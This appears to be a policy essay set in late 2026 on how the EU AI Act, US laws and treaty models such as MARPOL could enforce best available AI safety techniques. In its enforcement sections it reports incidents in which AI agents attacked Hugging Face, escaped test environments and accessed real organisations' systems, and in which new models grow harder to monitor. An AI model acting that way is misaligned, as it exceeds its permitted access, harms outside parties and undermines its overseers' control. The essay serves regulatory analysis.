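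The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines. In the example, the AI Office would ask why the signatory chose its testing method. The Commission can fine a company for ignoring the request or sending a misleading answer, even if the model turns out to be safe.

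If the answers are not enough, officials can evaluate the model themselves under Article 92. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including the source code and the model's weights (its parameters). It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the logs don't reveal the test questions. An outside expert could then try the published method and see whether the success rate rises to 20%.

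When choosing that expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but it narrows an already small field. In its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), the industry association CCIA Europe called for the draft procedure to include stronger rights of defence and better protection of the models' security.

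The Commission can next request measures under Article 93, such as better mitigations. A company may offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding. On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If the danger is urgent, the Commission can act on preliminary evidence of an infringement and keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine.

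Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's evidence without redactions, but they may not show the confidential parts to the company. The Commission has five years from the end of the infringement to impose the fine. Each request for information restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time a case spends in court. Signatories must keep their main technical records for at least ten years after release, so much of the evidence should still exist.

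### Would a fine change the decision?

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Below a turnover of €500 million, the higher figure is €15 million, so a provider with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it.

Suppose a provider has a turnover of $10 billion, so the maximum is $300 million, and it expects a fine of a tenth of that. Leaving out a technique saves it money unless

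chance of a fine × size of the fine > cost of the technique

For the $2 million training-data filter, the chance only has to exceed 2/30, or about 7%. For the classifier that costs $15 million a year, it has to exceed 50% a year. A penalty large enough to enforce a cheap technique can therefore be far too small to enforce an expensive one. The Commission could raise the fine but must keep it proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

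Losing the right to sell a model may worry the company more than a fine. If the model earns $5 million a day in Europe, a two-month suspension would cost about $300 million, as much as the maximum fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. But a suspension affects the company's customers too, so officials may hesitate to order one over a technique whose value specialists dispute.

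### Who has to prove what

Article 101 allows a fine only if the Commission finds that a provider broke the Act "intentionally or negligently". Showing that the provider ignored the Code isn't enough, because the Code is voluntary. In the example, the Commission would have to show that a better test existed when the company ran its own, that the company's test therefore fell short of Article 55, and that the company knew this or should have known. The case for negligence would be strong if the better test had been published a year earlier and several rivals used it, but not if it had been posted the week before release.

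A charge about mitigations is harder to prove than one about evaluation, because Article 55 applies the state of the art only to evaluation. The Commission would have to argue that, without a better filter, the company had failed to mitigate a systemic risk. Showing that a rival had such a filter wouldn't be enough.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that doesn't follow the Code must argue that its own method is adequate, and the Commission assesses its arguments.

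| Question | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Is the general approach adequate? | The Commission has already accepted the Code's approach | The company must make the case for its own |
| Why did the company choose this technique? | It must keep its reasons and show them on request | It has made no such promise, but must answer an Article 91 request |
| Did its conduct break the Act? | The Commission must establish this before a fine | Same |
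| Was the breach intentional or negligent? | The Commission must establish this before a fine | Same |
| How large should the fine be? | The Commission takes its Code commitments into account | It has no Code commitments to count |

The records that help a careful signatory can also be used against it. If an employee wrote "the new method would probably give a higher number" before the company chose the old one, the Commission has evidence of intent. A non-signatory that wrote nothing down is harder to catch, but it will also struggle to persuade officials that its approach was adequate.

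European privacy law puts more of the burden of proof on the organisation. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that an organisation sued for damages after a data breach must prove that its security was appropriate. The case concerned the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency. The court added that a successful attack doesn't by itself show that the security was inadequate. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to justify using an old test, instead of requiring officials to prove that the new one was better.

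### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably the better one, because his firm represents AI providers in the EU and saw the office's dealings with them first-hand.

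One group of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Those cases are much easier to check, because an official can see whether a summary exists without deciding what the state of the art is.

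The AI Office soon devoted much of its attention to two sets of incidents from the summer, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and breaches by Anthropic's models during tests. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission reports that the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

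On 6 November the office sent the two companies further questions. It asked how they had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

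KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

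The cases may depend on whether the Act covers testing at all. It exempts some research and development before a model goes on sale, and lawyers whom Constantin cites think this exemption covers the tests. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption would be harder to invoke for any model that was already on the market when it was tested.

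### Enough people to check?

In a parliamentary reply before the new powers took effect, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds. The Code's chairs had called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working to implement the Act in total. The unit therefore had roughly 40% of the staff they wanted. The office had about 70%, if all its employees work on the Act.

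If 15 providers had models with systemic risk, 40 people would be fewer than three per provider. They would have to read the regular Model Reports, investigate incidents, run evaluations and follow new research. Outside experts can do some of the testing, but an official still has to understand their results well enough to defend a decision in court. The chairs thought the quality of staff mattered as much as the number. They recommended that the Commission pay technical staff more and recruit them faster, as the UK's AI Security Institute does.

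Several civil society groups argued in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

### Fines for outdated security

Privacy regulators have more experience punishing firms that fall behind. They have fined firms under Article 32 of the GDPR, which refers to the state of the art, for running software that was years out of date.

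In its report on 2020, the data protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony described a €65,500 fine against a company with an online shop. The shop ran on a software version that had been obsolete since 2014 at the latest and no longer received security updates. It protected customers' passwords with an old method that was never meant for passwords, so an attacker could have worked them out. The authority had a simple standard to apply, because the software's maker had warned customers to stop using that version.

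The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces a nearly identical law, fined the construction company Interserve £4.4 million in 2022. An employee had opened a malicious email, and the attacker reached the personal data of up to 113,000 current and former staff. Interserve was using outdated operating systems and had not trained its staff properly. The ICO compared Interserve's security with published standards and with guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre.

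In 2025 the ICO fined Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million. Attackers had entered through a customer account that lacked multi-factor authentication and taken the data of 79,404 people. Advanced already used multi-factor authentication on many other systems, so it would have struggled to argue that the technique was unavailable.

All of these companies had neglected precautions that most security experts would have considered basic, and none had merely missed a recent discovery. In practice, then, the authorities were enforcing something close to the generally accepted rules of technology, the lowest level on the Kalkar scale. An AI regulator would at first find it hard to bring similar cases. Anyone can look up when support for a software product ends, but nobody announces that a method for testing AI models is out of date. The nearest equivalent might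 be a developer leaving its model open to a well-known attack for a year.

### Having a technique and running it properly

The British cases also show that a firm can have the right technique and still be unprotected. Interserve's antivirus software quarantined the malware and sent an alert, but the company didn't investigate thoroughly. The attacker kept access, compromised 283 systems, and uninstalled the antivirus software. An inspector checking only whether each technique was present would have found antivirus software at Interserve and multi-factor authentication at Advanced.

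Anthropic disclosed a similar failure on 30 July 2026. Its models were supposed to take cybersecurity tests in a simulated network isolated from the internet, but a configuration mistake gave the test environment live internet access. KultureGeek reports that the mistake occurred at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, and that as a result a model gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Isolating a test from the internet is a well-known technique, and the plan for these tests included it, so a regulator who checked only the plan would have found nothing wrong.

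An engineer could catch this kind of error with little effort by trying to open an outside website from within the test environment before each test and after any change to the settings. When a contractor sets up the environment, the developer should see the result for itself, because Article 55 places the duty to test on the provider.

Using a safeguard on only some traffic can be almost as bad as setting it up wrongly. Suppose a developer has a classifier that stops 95% of dangerous questions, but forgets to switch it on for a group of customers who send 5% of all requests. If dangerous questions come evenly from all customers, the classifier stops about 90% of them (95% × 95%). If attackers find the gap and open accounts in the unprotected group, it stops none of their questions. In both cases, the developer could truthfully state in its Model Report that it uses a state-of-the-art classifier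 on 95% of its traffic.

Lawmakers can cover these failures by defining a technique to include how it is operated, as EU pollution law does. Inspectors then need records from when the technique was in use, such as the settings for each test, the alerts and how staff responded to them. To check the training-data filter, inspectors could plant a few harmless marked documents in the raw training data and see whether any got through. If the filter read web pages but skipped scanned books, inspectors would find the marked books in the filtered data.

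### American laws and private incentives

American states rely more on publication and private inspection. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's SB 53, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum for a first violation is half the cost of the training-data filter, so even the certainty of a fine would not persuade a purely commercial developer to keep a promise to use the filter.

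Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. An auditor can discover problems that aren't visible in a published plan, such as a classifier that isn't switched on. But if she only compares a developer's conduct with its own plan, a developer with a modest plan will pass easily. To enforce a duty to use the best available technique, she would also have to know what other developers do and whether their methods work better.

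Insurers could check developers without any new law by inspecting customers and charging more to those that lack a precaution. But an insurer benefits only from preventing losses it has agreed to cover. If the filter lowers the chance of a disaster by one in a thousand, as in the earlier example, an insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million saves at most $500,000 on average, so it has no reason to offer a discount that would cover the $2 million filter. Insurers also have no past disasters from which to calculate premiums.

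Governments can set conditions when they buy AI services. If a contract would bring in $3 million in profit and requires the filter, the developer gains by installing it. Other customers benefit too, because the filter is part of the model's training. They might not benefit from a classifier, because the developer could switch it on only for the government. Procurement conditions also don't affect a developer that doesn't want the contract.

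The most prominent American agreement is voluntary and has no penalties. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. No court can enforce the accord itself, but a company that advertised an audit it had never had could face a case for deceiving its customers. The accord also covers Meta, which has not signed the EU's Code. However, an external auditor needs a standard to audit against, and if each company writes its own controls, a signatory without the filter can pass the audit.

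## Applying one standard across countries

European fines and American lawsuits affect only companies within reach of European regulators and American courts. A developer outside their reach can release a dangerous model that people in other countries can use over the internet. A country that requires all its own developers to use the best safety techniques is therefore still exposed to the least careful developer elsewhere.

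The protection from a standard that misses some developers depends on how hard attackers look for a weak model. In a hypothetical market, ten developers have equal shares, and their models each succeed at 8% of dangerous tasks. A hundred people each try one such task. Sixty use whatever model they already have, and forty look for the least protected one. Without any filters, about eight people succeed. If nine developers adopt the training-data filter, about four succeed, and if all ten adopt it, about one does. Covering nine-tenths of the developers therefore brings only a little over half of the benefit. The real share could be lower, because the people who look for a weak model are probably the most determined.

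### Which developers an EU duty reaches

The EU's AI Act applies to companies according to where they sell. A company in California or Shenzhen that places an advanced model on the EU market has the same duties as one in Paris. It can avoid them by staying out of the EU, but the more European customers it has, the more revenue it would lose. The Act has little effect on a foreign government laboratory that sells nothing.

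When a company does sell in Europe, whether people elsewhere benefit depends on the technique. Suppose a developer spends $102 million training a model with the filter. To sell an unfiltered version outside Europe, it would have to train a second model for $100 million, so it will probably sell the filtered one everywhere. The classifier costs $15 million a year if it runs worldwide, but only $3 million if the developer runs it just in Europe and Europe accounts for a fifth of the traffic. A purely commercial developer would save the other $12 million, and an attacker in Europe could then avoid the classifier by opening an account that appears to be in another country.

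### Oil tankers

Oil tankers provide some of the best evidence that a technical standard can work across borders. An empty tanker is unstable, so its crew takes on seawater as ballast. As USC Dornsife's *Who Calls the Shots on Ships’ Pollution?* explains, the crew must pump this water out before loading more oil, which causes pollution if the water has been in the cargo tanks. Crews also washed the tanks with seawater. Washing half the tanks of a 200,000-ton tanker could produce 300 to 1,000 tons of waste oil. An older legal analysis, *Toward Compatible International and Domestic Regimes of Civil Liability for Oil Pollution*, put marine pollution from tankers at over two million tons a year. Accidents caused only a small part of this pollution, although they got the publicity.

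Governments first tried to limit how much oil a ship could discharge. One limit was 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity, or about 13 tons for a 200,000-ton tanker. Oil companies supported this performance standard, partly because it cost less than compulsory equipment. A captain could meet it by letting the oil and water separate and keeping the oil on board. But that took time, and usually nobody was there in mid-ocean to measure what a ship released.

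MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, requires large new tankers to have segregated ballast tanks, which hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches the oil. Governments adopted the treaty in 1973 and revised it in 1978, and the combined text took effect in 1983, according to EIA UK's *Flexibility Mechanisms in the GPT* (2025). Each country has to write the rules into its own law. Barbados' *Merchant Shipping Oil Pollution Prevention Regulations 2025* (2025), for instance, have a section on separating ballast from cargo that covers new tankers of 20,000 tonnes and above.

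*Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) found that owners almost universally installed the tanks required by the equipment rule, while crews widely broke the discharge limits. Both rules applied to the same countries in the same years, and both gave shipping companies a strong financial reason to cheat, so Mitchell attributes the difference in compliance to the design of the rules.

A crew could break the discharge limit on any voyage without anyone's help. An owner who wanted to leave out the ballast tanks had to decide when ordering the ship, and needed a shipyard to build it, a classification society (a private body that inspects ships) to certify it and an insurer to cover it. These organizations were few and had little to gain from helping him. Even if he succeeded, a port inspector could still ask for the certificate or look at the tanks. In a companion paper, Mitchell (1994) concludes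 that the successful rules worked by preventing most violations, so governments had fewer offenders to catch and punish.

The history also shows the value of a powerful sponsor. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell, 1993) describes how leadership on the issue passed from Britain, which had moderate influence, to the United States, which cared much more about the environment and had far more power over other countries. Good design may explain why owners obeyed the equipment rule, but somebody first had to persuade governments to adopt it when the industry considered it expensive.

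### How a standard spreads from port to port

The economist Scott Barrett has explained how such a standard can spread once enough ports require it. Suppose the separate tanks cost an owner $2 million a year, and the ship earns $10 million a year, divided evenly among the ports it visits. The owner gains from installing them if

share of trade through ports with the rule × $10 million > $2 million

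The owner will therefore install the tanks once ports that require them handle more than 20% of the ship's trade. A port that acts alone before then mostly drives ships away. Once the share passes 20%, each port that adopts the rule makes it easier for the next to follow, because a port loses little traffic by requiring tanks that most ships already have. Ships without the tanks also become harder to resell, because many ports would turn them away.

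An AI developer can make the same calculation. If it earns $50 million a year and the filter costs $2 million, it should accept a European requirement as long as Europe provides more than 4% of its earnings. But unlike a tanker, which has to visit other countries to earn anything, a developer with a big enough home market never has to sell its model abroad. It can ignore foreign rules however many other countries adopt them, so the standard might not spread to its home country.

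### Treaties that require the best techniques

Governments have also written best-technique duties into treaties. The *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001) covers toxic chemicals that last for years and travel long distances. Some of them, such as dioxins, form by accident when waste burns. SPREP, the environment agency of the Pacific islands, summarises Article 5 as a duty to reduce or eliminate these accidental releases and promote the best available techniques.

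The binding part of the treaty is fairly short. Members must require the best available techniques in new plants of the most important types, listed in Annex C, but only have to promote them in existing plants. Most of the technical detail is in non-binding guidance, including UNEP's *Guidelines on Best Available Techniques and Guidance on Best Environmental Practices*, which covers the main industrial processes one by one. A country can join without knowing exactly what the guidelines will recommend in ten years, but other members can't use the guidelines alone to demand that it replace incinerators they consider outdated.

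The Minamata Convention on mercury has a similar structure. It requires the best techniques in new plants, such as coal-fired power stations, and gives members more time and a wider choice of measures for existing ones. Both treaties also provide for financial and technical help to poorer countries, which might otherwise stay out because they couldn't afford to comply. Few poorer countries have companies that train the most advanced AI models, so help under an AI treaty would consist mainly of testing tools and training for officials.

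Treaties go out of date like other laws, but amending them is slower because many governments have to agree. One solution is to keep technical detail out of the treaty. In 2009 the members of a separate agreement on persistent pollutants, which covers mainly Europe and North America, moved three parts of its technical annex to a guidance document, according to UNECE, the UN commission that administers the agreement.

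Under the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a panel of technical and economic experts reports regularly on which substitutes work and what they cost. Members can then tighten the timetable for a chemical the protocol already covers, without negotiating another treaty. The reports also help them judge whether a firm that asks for an exemption has no alternative.

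An AI panel could do the same for the training-data filter. It could report one year that the filter had worked only on small models, and the next year that three developers had used it successfully at full scale. Getting the information would be difficult, because the filter's inventor may not want to share it in the way that a company selling a substitute for an ozone-damaging chemical does.

### Which AI safety measures can outsiders see?

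A port inspector can look at a ship's ballast tank but can't see how an AI model was trained. Some AI safety measures are still much easier to check from outside than others.

| Measure | How a foreign inspector could check it | Needs the company's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on AI-generated images | Run a detector on the images | Hardly, if the detector is public |
| Classifier on a public service | Send test questions from ordinary accounts in several countries | No, but the company may recognise the questions |
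| Protection of a stored model against theft | Inspect the building, the hardware and the access records | Yes |
| Training-data filter | Examine the training data and the records of its preparation | Yes |
| The company's own dangerous-capability tests | Repeat them, or read the raw results | Yes, for anything beyond what an ordinary account allows |

Marks on images are the most like a ballast tank, followed by a classifier on a public service. The last three need something like the ship's certificate, which lets an inspector in one country rely on work done in another. The certificate's reliability depends on the test behind it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. A classification society doesn't have this problem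 with a ballast tank, because the tank keeps seawater apart from oil in any ocean.

A system of certifiers has some support. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations, calls on all developers of the most advanced models to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Under the letter's conditions, developers should not own or govern these evaluators, or make any payment depend on what they find. Each developer should use several organisations and let them publish their methods and disagreements. These conditions would make a foreign regulator more willing to trust an evaluator's findings. But no government has signed the letter, and it does not set a level of safety for the models.

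The difference in visibility could also lead governments to choose the wrong techniques. If they can agree only on what they can check, they might require marks on images worldwide and leave biological safeguards to each developer. With tankers, the measure inspectors could see also physically kept oil out of the ballast water, but AI measures that are easy to check won't necessarily be as effective.

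The nearest equivalent to the shipyards may be the companies that make advanced chips, because there are few of them and a developer can't train a leading model without their products. The United States already controls who can buy the chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese customers can buy under licence. New rules of 16 November 2026 also restrict Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. A government could, in principle, make a safety inspection a condition of a licence to buy chips.

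That would work only on developers who need the licence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese customers were ordering few H200 chips because they were trying to build their own, although he thought they were many years behind. A chip maker also couldn't tell whether a customer had filtered its training data. It could refuse to supply a developer that lacked a certificate, as an insurer could refuse to cover an uncertified ship, but an evaluator would still have to check the developer.

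### Openly released models

The tanker comparison is weakest for models that anyone can download. A tanker without ballast tanks can pollute only with its own oil, but people in any country can copy and run a released model. Anyone running a copy can leave out the classifier and, with some extra training, stop the model from refusing dangerous requests, though the training-data filter is harder to undo.

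Suppose two downloadable models each succeed at 1% of dangerous tasks when released. One developer used the filter, and the other only trained its model to refuse. An attacker then spends $10,000 on further training, which raises the filtered model's success rate to 4% and the other's to 20%. An inspector who tested both models as released would have seen no difference. A common standard for downloadable models should therefore apply to the model after realistic tampering, and inspectors would have to test a tampered version before release.

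Even a good standard would not cover a developer in a country that hadn't adopted it. Other governments could forbid companies to use that developer's model, or forbid websites to host it. Law-abiding businesses would probably comply, but an attacker who obtained a single copy could still use the model.

A downloadable model that succeeds at 8% of dangerous tasks would also strengthen "marginal risk" arguments, since a company whose own model succeeds at 8% could claim that a filter would protect nobody. That claim is fair for those tasks if the attacker could find and run the downloadable model, but it doesn't apply to a more capable model that succeeds at tasks the downloadable one can't do. As long as the most capable models stay on company servers, strict rules for them can still delay the most serious dangers and give hospitals, laboratories and software companies time to prepare.

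### Cooperation in late 2026

Governments have made the most progress on testing methods. A network of public AI institutes founded in 2024 has ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya, the UK and the United States, but not China. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and the UK became its coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document on best practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

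The guidance doesn't bind developers, but common testing methods could let countries with different laws rely on each other's certificates. Each government would still have to decide which results were good enough.

The United States and China are at an earlier stage. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, and that he left chip export controls out of the proposal. Later that week, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such alerts and a regular dialogue about risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, the American one referring to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

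InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not said when the US-China channel for AI incidents would open, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share. The consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other country. Even a simple alert system would therefore depend on some matching domestic law in the two countries.

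Bessent went a little further in a November speech, saying he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives a similar account. Such an exchange could help most with downloadable models, which nobody can fix after release. But it wouldn't commit either country to requiring those practices, and each has a reason to withhold tests that would reveal what its own models can do.

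After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Like the limit on oil discharges, the promise is harder to check than the rule on ballast tanks, because an outsider can't see whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

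The rivalry over chips makes a stronger agreement less likely. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the American restrictions of 16 November, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The United States was the powerful sponsor behind the tanker rules, so a binding international standard for AI would need either a change in US policy or another sponsor. The EU could use access to its market to put pressure on developers, but only on those that sell there.
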